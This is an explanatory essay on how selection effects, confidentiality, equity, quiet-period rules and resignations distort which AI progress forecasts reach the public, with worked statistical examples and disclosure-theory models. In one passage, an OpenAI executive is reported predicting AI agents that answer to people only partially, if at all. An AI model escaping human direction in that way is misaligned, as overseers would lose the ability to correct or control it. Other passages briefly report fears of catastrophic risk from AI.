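# Selection effects on which AI progress forecasts reach the public

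## How a private belief about AI becomes a public forecast

An AI forecast is a statement about when AI systems will reach some level of ability, and how likely that is. Governments, companies and ordinary people plan around such forecasts, but they mostly see summaries, such as the median of a survey, a figure on a forecasting website, or a year that a chief executive mentioned in an interview. Many more people have a view on the same question but never publish it. When their views differ from those of the people who publish, the published forecasts don't reflect what people believe, which statisticians call a selection effect.

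For AI, the direction of the distortion is not obvious, because two opposite effects can occur at once. If insiders with access to a company's unreleased models, research results or plans expect early dates and keep quiet, the public average comes out too late. But people who expect drastic change soon have more reason to write about it than people who expect little change, and that makes the public average too early.

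### Milestone, probability and date

A usable forecast names a milestone, meaning a defined event in AI progress, and attaches probabilities to dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for such a forecast in its repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is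 2050.

Half of 80% is 40%, so these experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, although the institute's headline gives the answer simply as 2050. They would give even odds for a later year, around 2057 assuming a straight line through their other answers. These estimates are rough, since medians from two questions need not describe any one person. A person's timeline is their full set of probabilities over dates, and the single year that other people quote from it often leaves out some of that information.

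Some forecasts also leave the milestone undefined. The 2026 *State of AI Report*, published by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether that prediction can be graded, Lee (2026) points out that other forecasting groups write down their definition first.

A forecast's date depends heavily on how the event is defined. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), researchers' combined answers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put even odds of the full automation of every occupation at 2116. Dates also depend on which stage of progress counts as the event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the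 moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in products and its effects on society. An insider could see a system that met every condition of the LEAP milestone except being "commercially available", and the panel would rightly say that the milestone had not been reached.

### The main kinds of public forecast

In an expert survey, a large group answers the same questions. The work by Grace and colleagues is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The 2047 figure was 13 years earlier than the previous year's.

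Forecasting platforms let anyone enter a prediction and reward accuracy through a scoring rule or a market price. The best known is Metaculus. As of February 2026, its forecasters averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Metaculus uses its own definition of AGI, which includes robotics.

Company leaders give their forecasts in interviews, essays and submissions to governments. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and at Davos in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates within one to two years, as Sarma and colleagues record. Such statements seldom include a probability distribution and often don't clearly define the AI they predict.

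Other forecasts come from scenarios and quantitative models, which extrapolate from trends in computing power, research speed or measured capability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its model every few months. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They were influenced most by *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the evaluation nonprofit METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

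Anyone can combine sources like these into a public aggregate by computing a median, mean or range. The sources disagree by decades, partly because they forecast different milestones. They also draw on different people. 80,000 Hours observes that company leaders are selected for optimism about AI and have funds to raise, but also have the best view of the next generation of systems. It says Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI.

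### Five places where a forecast can drop out

Selection begins before anyone has a forecast to publish, because most people never form a careful view about AI timelines, and those who do disproportionately work on AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, so experts' forecasts skew early, and it puts the size of the effect at decades. This selection may well happen, but recent evidence goes against the conclusion that experts expect AI too soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that AI experts underestimated progress, though by less than the general public did.

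*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Twenty-five interviews cannot show whether the company researchers had seen more or whether people who already believed in explosive growth took the company jobs.

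The next step is getting permission to publish. Someone with a well-founded view may not be allowed to share it, or may be allowed to share the view but not the evidence for it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Even without that evidence, the conclusions were news to outsiders. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would produce a speed-up as large as the conclusions implied by November.

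People who are free to share a forecast still need a reason to do so. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives two reasons why early dates are more likely to be stated. People tend to state beliefs that they think others do not share, which favours very early and very late dates alike. And people who expect human-level AI in ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more. Anonymity makes speaking less risky but does not give people a reason to speak. Field and colleagues promised anonymity to the 182 researchers they invited, and 25 took part.

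Someone must then notice the forecast and record it. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a collector of predictions will write it down. The others will describe a 2050 without it, so the collector will find no prediction in their books. Deliberate collections also filter forecasts. The website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions", and by September 2026 one of its five settled entries had come true. A reader of that list would conclude that AI forecasters exaggerate. Todd, who looked at surveys and panels as well as company leaders, concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Both tallies can be accurate, because they cover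 different forecasts.

Last, an analyst decides what to average and how. ESPAI respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst then has to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and that both steps call for judgement.

A forecast's publication probability is the chance that it becomes public, given the kind of person who holds it. This is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, so a very low chance at any one stage makes the whole probability low. If one insider in ten is free to speak, and half of those choose to, the publication probability for insiders is at most 5%, even if journalists quote everyone who speaks.

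### How far selection moves the average

There is an exact way to write down what these filters do to a mean. Let F be a person's forecast year, p their publication probability, and E[ ] an average over everyone who holds a forecast. Each forecast enters the published pool in proportion to p, so the published mean is E[pF] / E[p]. Subtract the mean of all forecasts held, E[F], and the difference is (E[pF] − E[p]E[F]) / E[p]. The top line is the definition of a covariance, so:

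published mean − true mean = Cov(F, p) / E[p]

The "true mean" here is the mean of what people believe, which may be far from the right answer. The covariance is positive when people who expect later dates publish more often than people who expect earlier ones, and the published mean is then too late. If the publication rate is unrelated to the date people expect, the covariance is zero and the published mean is not biased, even if only 5% of people publish.

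Meng (2018) gives this identity for data of any kind in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Meng records each person as one if they ended up in the data and zero if they didn't, which makes the identity exact. If probabilities replace the ones and zeros, the identity approximates what to expect on average.

This example uses invented numbers to apply two sets of publication probabilities to 100 people. In the first, employers keep insiders quiet and everyone else speaks fairly freely. In the second, insiders are keen to talk and sceptics see little point in announcing that nothing will happen soon.

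| Group | People | Forecast | Quiet insiders: chance of publishing | Published | Keen insiders: chance of publishing | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 20 | 2029 | 5% | 1 | 40% | 8 |
| Researchers | 50 | 2035 | 30% | 15 | 20% | 10 |
| Sceptics | 30 | 2045 | 30% | 9 | 10% | 3 |
| Everyone | 100 | mean 2036.8 | 25% | 25, mean 2038.4 | 21% | 21, mean 2034.1 |

With quiet insiders, the covariance is 0.39, and dividing it by 0.25 puts the published mean about 1.6 years too late. With keen insiders, the covariance is −0.558, and dividing it by 0.21 puts the published mean about 2.7 years too early. Everyone's beliefs are the same in both cases. The direction of the bias depends on which filter dominates, and an outsider can't tell which one does from the published forecasts alone.

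Even a weak filter can do this. Meng also writes the bias as the product of the correlation between a person's value and whether they appear in the data, a term that shrinks as coverage grows, and the spread of values in the population. In the example, the correlations are only about 0.15 and −0.24. In Meng's own case, a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it meant that some 2.3 million answers would have been about as informative as a random sample of 400. Collecting more forecasts through the same filters makes their average steadier but does not reduce its bias.

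Most public aggregates of AI forecasts are medians, which can hide selection effects. In the example, the median is 2035 for the whole group and for both published samples, because the researchers' forecasts fall in the middle of all three. But the share of people who expect the milestone before 2030 is 20% in the whole group, 4% in the published sample when insiders are quiet, and 38% when they are keen to publish. That share may matter more than the median to a government deciding whether to prepare for early arrival.

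### Selection, shading and error

Selection affects which forecasts appear, but each forecast still matches what its owner believes. Shading occurs when a person publishes a forecast that differs from their real belief. The identity can't account for shading because it assumes, as Meng stresses, that the recorded values can be trusted. Shading is also hard to detect, because doing so requires knowing the person's private view.

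One recent case comes close to a shaded forecast, though it concerns an estimate of the present. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research considerably faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, says the private version of the report expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. The public statement agrees with that central estimate, so any shading was in how confident Anthropic sounded.

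Public forecasts can be wrong even when people publish exactly what they think, simply because they are mistaken. Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years. Selection surely had some effect on who answered the survey, but it is hard to believe that the researchers who ignored it would have moved the median by 28 years.

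Error, shading and selection can also offset each other. In the case with keen insiders, suppose the eight insiders who publish all say 2031 when they believe 2029, so as not to sound extreme. The published mean rises from 2034.1 to 2034.9. If the milestone arrives in 2032, that mean is 2.9 years too late. Error adds 4.8 years and shading adds 0.8, while selection subtracts 2.7. An analyst who corrected for selection but took the published dates at face value would move the mean to about 2037, further from 2032 than the uncorrected mean.

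## What company insiders know and why they keep quiet

Insiders' forecasts may differ from outsiders' partly because insiders see some evidence earlier. One estimate is that they see it a few months earlier.

### How far ahead insiders can see

The estimate comes from *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders that the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published in May 2026. Buck, who drafted it, imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months and a job at a frontier AI company, with access to whatever its staff normally see. The information gap is the value of n at which he would find the two equally useful. His median guess is 2.5 months.

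He reached this estimate by judging how much more employees learn than he does about three kinds of inside information. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, though he would like someone to run a proper survey. He thinks employees' biggest advantage is in safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and what goes wrong when they do. He thinks early knowledge of what new models can do comes second, and that secrets about algorithms and architecture have mattered least.

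Some past secrets lasted much longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished the main training run for GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model. For about ten months, it kept secret the work behind o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. An outsider who had known about GPT-4 or o1 in advance would have had good reason to expect faster progress. But inside knowledge can also give reason to expect slower progress. Buck believes that OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up one method of training AI agents would not be enough for massive gains.

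His estimate is lower than these cases suggest because he thinks companies now have fewer big secrets and release models sooner. Anthropic, for example, published evaluation results for its Mythos model one month after it began using the model internally.

Buck isn't very sure of the number, and it's an estimate for someone in his position. He talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time, so someone who relies on the news would learn more from a company job than he would. He is also measuring how useful the information is for making AI go well. Much of what he would learn, such as details of safety training, would help little in predicting when a milestone will arrive.

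Employees don't see everything either. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap between what an outside researcher like him knows and what the chief executive knows. Amodei talks unusually openly to Anthropic's staff but has said that the company strictly controls which employees can see which key facts about AI progress, according to *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Staff know their rivals' plans mostly through rumour. Even people who have used a model for months can misjudge it. The public reaction to ChatGPT, for example, surprised the people who had built it.

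Getting news 2.5 months early could shift an insider's forecast by much more than 2.5 months. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. At that rate, 2.5 months of news would shift a forecast by about 2.7 years. This is probably near the top of the range, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys.

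Even a gap of 2.7 years between insiders' mean forecast and everyone else's would barely move the public mean. If every insider stayed silent and everyone else published at the same rate, the published mean would be too late by that gap multiplied by the insiders' share of all forecasters. With 20 insiders in every 100 forecasters, which is surely too many, it would be about half a year too late. For the bias to be larger, insiders would have to differ for other reasons, such as having joined an AI company because they already expected AGI soon.

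The public loses more when insiders withhold evidence than when they withhold forecasts, because evidence can change what outsiders believe. When METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, forecasters at the AI Futures Project revised their forecast dates. If METR had not published it, their public forecasts would still have matched their beliefs, but those beliefs would have rested on less information. Correcting for which forecasts get published could not have recovered that revision.

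### Why the gap may be widening

Buck expects the gap to shrink for a while, as competition forces companies to release models quickly, and then perhaps to grow a great deal. If one company pulls far ahead because its own AI speeds up its research, it will face less pressure to release models and can keep its best ones for internal use. Faster progress also means that the same release delay leaves public models further behind internal ones.

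By November 2026, the gap appeared to be widening. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models, and that some people want to reserve future ones for internal use.

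Buck imagined a company that holds models back because it is comfortably ahead, whereas these employees want to hold them back out of fear. Either way, outsiders would fall behind. In replies to Axios, OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay models, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even when doing so is costly.

Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist about safety, so the report may overstate how many of their colleagues agree. It also doesn't estimate the gap in months. But outsiders can learn roughly how capable a model is long before they can use it, because the companies announce results from unreleased models. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

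Part of the gap between what insiders and the public know comes from money. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens, or pieces of words, in about 36 hours. That is roughly ten times what a $200-a-month subscription allows in that time. Anyone could buy that much output from a public model for about $1,250, but few people do. Most therefore judge AI progress from weaker models, which they also use much less.

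### Confidentiality and exit agreements

Employment contracts at AI companies normally forbid staff to reveal trade secrets. A forecast date is rarely a trade secret, so an engineer can usually say "2028" but often can't explain why. Readers then have little reason to prefer the engineer's date to anyone else's. Confidentiality restricts all employees, whatever they believe, but not outsiders. If insiders expect earlier dates than outsiders do, confidentiality biases the average published forecast toward later dates.

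In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an unusually strict non-disparagement agreement. It forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the passage of the report quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. For many, these shares were probably worth millions of dollars.

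OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known that the company had threatened to take back vested equity. According to Business Insider, Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

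OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. It told former employees that it had never cancelled any vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reports that it also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, except where the clause was mutual. OpenAI has since updated its whistleblower policy too, after Anthropic took similar steps, according to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

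The release covered only criticism, so former staff still could not share confidential evidence. US labour law also does not protect everyone from such clauses at other companies. The National Labor Relations Board severely restricted them in severance agreements in 2023, but its decision does not apply to supervisors (IT Brew, 2024), who often know more than the people they manage.

OpenAI's old agreement discouraged former employees from criticising the company, which affected some forecasts more than others. A former employee could predict that AI would cure most diseases by 2030 without criticising OpenAI. It was riskier to say that the company would soon build something it could not control, or that its promises were hype and AGI was decades away. The agreement therefore discouraged some very early forecasts and some very late ones, and its effect on the average depended on which were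 more common. If most of the critics were alarmed by fast progress, as the public resignations since then suggest, the agreement made the average public forecast later than it would otherwise have been.

Because the agreement was itself secret, the silence was also misleading. Until May 2024, a reader who noticed that few former OpenAI employees were raising the alarm could reasonably have concluded that few were worried.

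### Shares in the company

Employees who are free to criticise their company may still own a large stake in it. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion of its shares when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees must hold far more than recent ones. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reports that Anthropic had also considered unusually long lock-up periods, during which existing shareholders may not sell. The longer employees have to wait to sell, the longer their wealth depends on what investors think of the company.

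Employees have a reason to avoid statements that could lower the share price. An insider who thinks progress is about to stall has the most obvious reason to keep quiet, since investors are paying for future growth. One who expects dangerous AI soon may worry that saying so will bring regulation. But an employee who expects AI to become enormously useful within a few years can say so and perhaps gain from it.

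Unlike a confidentiality contract, equity discourages insiders from speaking according to what they believe. When it keeps sceptics quiet, the average public forecast becomes earlier, and when it keeps alarmed insiders quiet, the average becomes later. Equity also tempts optimists to exaggerate, which changes what they say rather than who speaks. There is no good count of sceptics inside AI companies, so the size and direction of the combined effect are unclear.

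The incentive may also be weaker than the sums suggest. One engineer's forecast for 2029 will hardly move the share price of a company with thousands of employees and many analysts following it. Employees may be more afraid of losing their unvested shares, which they forfeit if they quit or are fired. That fear ends when the shares vest, and it affects employees whatever their views.

### Rules around a share offering

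US securities law restricts what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares to the public. *Quiet Period*, an official explanation for investors, says the restrictions last at least from the filing of a registration statement until the regulator declares it effective. During that time, the company must be careful about anything that might count as an "offer" of its shares, a term that regulators and courts interpret broadly enough to include communications that could create public interest in the company. It may still release ordinary factual business information.

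The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025) says that the regulator may object even to statements about the growth of a company's industry. If the head of an AI company predicts that AI will do most office work in three years, the prediction is hard to separate from a claim about growth, so a cautious lawyer would advise against making it.

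Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026, according to Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* (2026). OpenAI announced its own confidential filing about a week later, though Morningstar notes that OpenAI had not decided when to sell shares. Leaders of two of the most advanced AI companies therefore had legal reasons to say less for much of 2026. Quiet-period rules mainly affect executives and others who speak for a company. They discourage promotional forecasts more than warnings, which have a place in the prospectus. Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its own technology could put humanity at risk. Executives' forecasts tend to be early, so when executives say less, the average public forecast becomes later for a few months.

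Companies still promoted themselves during the quiet period. An OpenAI executive predicted that future AI agents would pay for their own computing power and answer to people only partially, if at all, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Before SpaceX's offering, its investor website linked to a video interview with the company's finance chief. Someone who had worked on dozens of offerings told The Information, "I have never seen anything like that." If companies can promote themselves this openly while selling shares, the law probably keeps only a few forecasts from the public.

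Once a company is listed, insider trading law starts to matter for ordinary staff, who may not trade on important information that the public lacks. In July 2026, 茄子 reports, Anthropic was considering requiring employees to sell their shares only under plans fixed in advance, so that it could keep sharing information freely inside the company without exposing staff to accusations of insider trading. Only 13% of companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, require or encourage such plans even for directors and top executives. The proposal suggests that Anthropic thinks many ordinary employees know things that could move its share price. US law can also punish insiders who tip off other people to trade, which gives staff another reason to keep their evidence to themselves. These restrictions cover both good and bad news and last long after the quiet period ends.

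### Loyalty and careers

Many employees keep quiet without being required to, because they believe in the company or want to keep working in the industry. Buck's contacts in AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company believes it is the only responsible AI lab, so it races to get there first. Someone who shares that belief might think that embarrassing the company would help a less careful rival.

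Loyalty doesn't keep everyone who is alarmed quiet, though. The day after Coxon announced his resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). AI can kill everyone by 2036 only if AI capable of doing so exists by then, so he must put the chance of that above 10% as well. But his median date for such AI could be almost any year, so an analyst could not add his statement to an average of forecasts.

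Employees risk most by contradicting their employer's message. Anthropic's chief executive has predicted powerful AI within a few years and says openly that it is dangerous, so an employee who says the same is hardly being disloyal. It may be harder for an employee to say that AGI is thirty years away and that the company's plans make no sense. If so, loyalty at such a company silences sceptics most and makes the average public forecast too early. At a company whose leaders play down both the speed of AI progress and its danger, loyalty would have the opposite effect. This is an inference from incentives, and sceptics may be rare at AI companies because few apply.

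### The fear of speeding up a race

Some people keep quiet because they think a convincing forecast would help bring about what it predicts. Suppose a researcher expects AGI by 2029 because they think two known techniques will work far better together than others realise. To persuade a sceptic, the researcher would have to name the techniques, and a rival company could then try them. Even without technical details, a strong argument that AGI is near might persuade investors to spend more and governments to compete harder.

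Anthropic said it withheld evidence from METR's published findings because sharing it could speed up other developers. A company may also want to protect its lead, and an outsider can't easily tell caution from self-interest. Two people could withhold the same argument, one because they think nobody should build AGI soon and the other because they worry a rival might build it first.

The wish to keep a dangerous method secret depends more than any other motive on what the forecaster believes. It affects people who expect AGI soon and think they know how it will happen, whether or not they work for a company. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away has no such method to hide. This secrecy therefore makes the average public forecast too late, and the forecasts it removes may be among the best informed.

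A worried researcher could still publish a probability for each year and say that part of the reasoning is private. This would give rivals little technical help, and analysts could include the forecast in an average. But readers would have to take the private reasoning on trust, and the researcher could not answer objections without revealing it, so readers might well dismiss the forecast even if it were right.

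Another argument for short timelines would probably not speed up AI development much now. When few people took AGI seriously, a persuasive one could have drawn in new competitors. By 2026, the leading companies were already racing, their chief executives were predicting powerful AI within years, and everyone in a position to build AGI had heard that it might be close. Revealing a specific technique is still dangerous because it could save another company months of work. Fear of a race is therefore a much better reason to withhold technical methods than to withhold timeline forecasts.

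### What resignations reveal

Some insiders speak publicly only when they leave. Coxon's posts about his resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that "superhuman systems" able to hack anything would arrive soon, and that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability and did not say what share of his colleagues believed this.

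The Anthropic whistleblower left the company after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing more to gain from raising its valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Giving up his Anthropic shares makes his account more credible because it showed that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecast is accurate.

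Resignations like his are a poor guide to what insiders as a group believe. An employee who expects imminent disaster has reason to quit and warn the public. One who thinks progress is slowing may leave for a better job, post a thank-you message and never mention AGI. Journalists are also far more likely to report the warning.

Some invented numbers show how strong this filter can be. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are alarmed and expect a milestone in 2028, while the other 900 expect it in 2032. The mean forecast is 2031.6. If 5% of the alarmed employees resign and publish their forecasts, but only 0.1% of the others do, the public hears from about six people, five of them alarmed. Their mean forecast is about 2028.6, three years earlier than the company's.

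Former employees of AI companies can influence public forecasts for years after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in its leadership, and later founded the AI Futures Project, whose scenarios and regular updates have made early dates for advanced AI much more prominent. A former employee who expected slow progress would have had less reason to start an organisation to publicise that view.

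Anthropic's listing may change who leaves. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo asks whether newly rich staff will quit. Once they can sell their shares, worried employees will find it easier to afford Coxon's choice, and more of them may speak out. But wealth also makes it easier to leave for ordinary reasons, and employees who do so will probably not share their forecasts publicly.

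## What AI companies choose to disclose

Contracts, shares and loyalty limit what individual employees say. The company itself has much more freedom, and economists have a theory of what companies choose to disclose. The theory works well for profits and product tests but less well for forecasts of AI progress. The reasons for this difference help readers interpret what Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026.

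### Why silence should unravel

Suppose a company's news is a number from 0 to 1, every number is equally likely, and investors value the company at whatever they believe the number to be. The company can prove its number for free, and everyone knows it has one. If all such companies kept quiet, investors would value each at the average, 0.5, so every company above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Investors would then infer that the silent companies are below 0.5 and value them at 0.25. Now the companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would do better by publishing, which would lower the value of the remaining silent companies to 0.125. This would repeat until only a company at 0, the worst possible news, had nothing to gain by publishing.

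Economists use the term "unravelling" for the argument that companies will disclose what they know because buyers treat silence with suspicion. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out the argument. It also assumes that a company can withhold information but can't publish false information. If these conditions held for AI companies, the public would already know what the companies expect.

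### Why bad news can stay hidden

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the assumption that everyone knows the company has news. The company may have none because it never ran the test or is still waiting for the results. It can't prove that it has no news, so a company with bad news can pass for one without any by staying silent.

Let q be the probability that the company is informed, and let t be the number at which it does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet. A silent company may be uninformed, which has probability 1 − q and an average value of 0.5. Or it may be informed with news below t, which has probability qt and an average value of t/2. Investors therefore value a silent company at:

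[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

At the threshold this must equal t, because a company there gets the same value either way. Setting the two equal gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the solution is:

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Chance the company is informed | It hides news below | Overall chance of silence | Silent companies that are hiding news | Mean of published news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
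| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 0.62 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 0.55 |

The true mean is 0.5 in every row. When a company has a 50% chance of being informed, someone who averaged only the published numbers would overestimate the mean by about 0.21, even though every published number is accurate. The covariance formula describes this kind of selection effect, with a publication probability of zero below the threshold and q above it. As outsiders become surer that the company knows something, it has to publish worse news, and they become more suspicious when it still stays silent.

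Verrecchia (1983) showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* that a cost of publishing can also keep news hidden. The news might help rivals, for example. If everyone knows that the company is informed but publishing costs it 0.1, it stays silent when its value is below 0.2. At 0.2, publishing would leave it with 0.1, which is what investors think a silent company is worth.

Dye's model describes AI companies' internal measurements quite well, because outsiders rarely know which tests or staff surveys a company has run. If Anthropic had surveyed its employees and disliked the answers, it could have kept them private, and nobody outside would have known to ask. The internal measurements that companies disclose are therefore probably more flattering than the ones they withhold.

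### Why forecasts fit the theory badly

Whether a forecast flatters a company depends on who reads it. Investors will usually welcome a forecast that AI will automate most research by 2028, but the same forecast may frighten a regulator, attract an ambitious recruit and prompt a rival to spend more. A forecast of slow progress would reassure the regulator and alarm the investor. Silence is ambiguous too, since an investor may take it as a sign of stagnation and a regulator as a sign of danger. Unravelling, in which companies disclose because their silence would be read as bad news, can't start here because audiences don't agree on what the bad news would be.

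A forecast is also nearly impossible to verify when it is made. Mathematicians can check a proof that a company's AI model found, but the company can't prove that AGI will arrive in 2028. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative, but that it becomes less precise as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, and conveys nothing if they diverge far enough. On this account, a chief executive who says "within a few years" may be telling investors about as much as they would believe. A more precise date would add little, since investors would suspect the executive of choosing it to please them.

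Having several audiences can make a company more honest. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a speaker who would mislead each of two listeners in private can sometimes be credible when both are listening. In an invented example, a company gains 4 units from investors for each year by which it makes AGI sound closer, and loses 3 units with regulators. Exaggerating in either direction also damages its credibility, which loses it units equal to the square of the number of years. If it spoke only to investors, it would do best to give a date two years earlier than it believes. If it spoke only to regulators, it would do best to give one a year and a half later. Speaking to both, it would do best to give one half a year earlier.

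It is therefore worth comparing what one company tells different audiences. Anthropic has given unusually good material for this.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its employees when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The question was only about technical ability, not whether anyone would use AI for the job. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) compared the answers of 1,334 staff with those of 10,980 US adults. It found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

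The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today but disagreed about the future, including the future of their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work, but only 5% of US workers thought the same of theirs. Sacher and colleagues also fed the answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The median employee's beliefs implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. The US economy usually grows by 2% or 3% a year.

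The gap may be somewhat larger than the headline figures suggest. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the survey, explains that adults could answer "don't know" and that the analysis excluded those who did, between 12% and 21% depending on the question. If they were counted, 39% of adults with an opinion would become roughly 31% to 34% of all adults surveyed. Employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. When the polling firm Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%.

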